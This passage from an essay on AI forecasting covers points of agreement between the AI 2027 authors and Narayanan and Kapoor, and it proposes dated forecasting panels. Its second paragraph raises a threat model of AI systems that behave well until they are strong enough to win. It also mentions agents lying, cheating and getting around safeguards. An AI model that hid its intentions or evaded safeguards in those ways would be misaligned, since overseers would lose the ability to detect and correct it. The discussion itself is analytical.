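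Two groups of rivals have already done some of this work. In November 2025 several *AI 2027* authors joined Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly as earlier technologies did, in a statement of common ground. They agreed that nobody had solved the problem of aligning AI with human intentions, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should watch for a secret, rapid acceleration of AI research. They also agreed that AI able to do virtually all human work would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, but they still disagreed about how likely it was to arrive soon. Similarly, the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration gave a 30 percent chance that AI would do humanity severe harm within a thousand years, not far below the concerned camp's 40 percent. Much of the disagreement seems to be about when powerful AI will arrive and how much warning people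 will have, and a panel can make dated forecasts about both.

This method fails for anyone who thinks the first clear sign of danger will be the catastrophe itself. If AI systems would behave well until they were strong enough to win, a concerned forecaster would have no reason to relax in 2028 because nothing had escaped. Planned Obsolescence notes that writers ten or fifteen years ago often imagined superintelligence arriving without warning, whereas there are now thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and getting around safeguards. That makes it more likely that a panel could watch for smaller failures before a serious one, though the most dangerous system might still give no sign.
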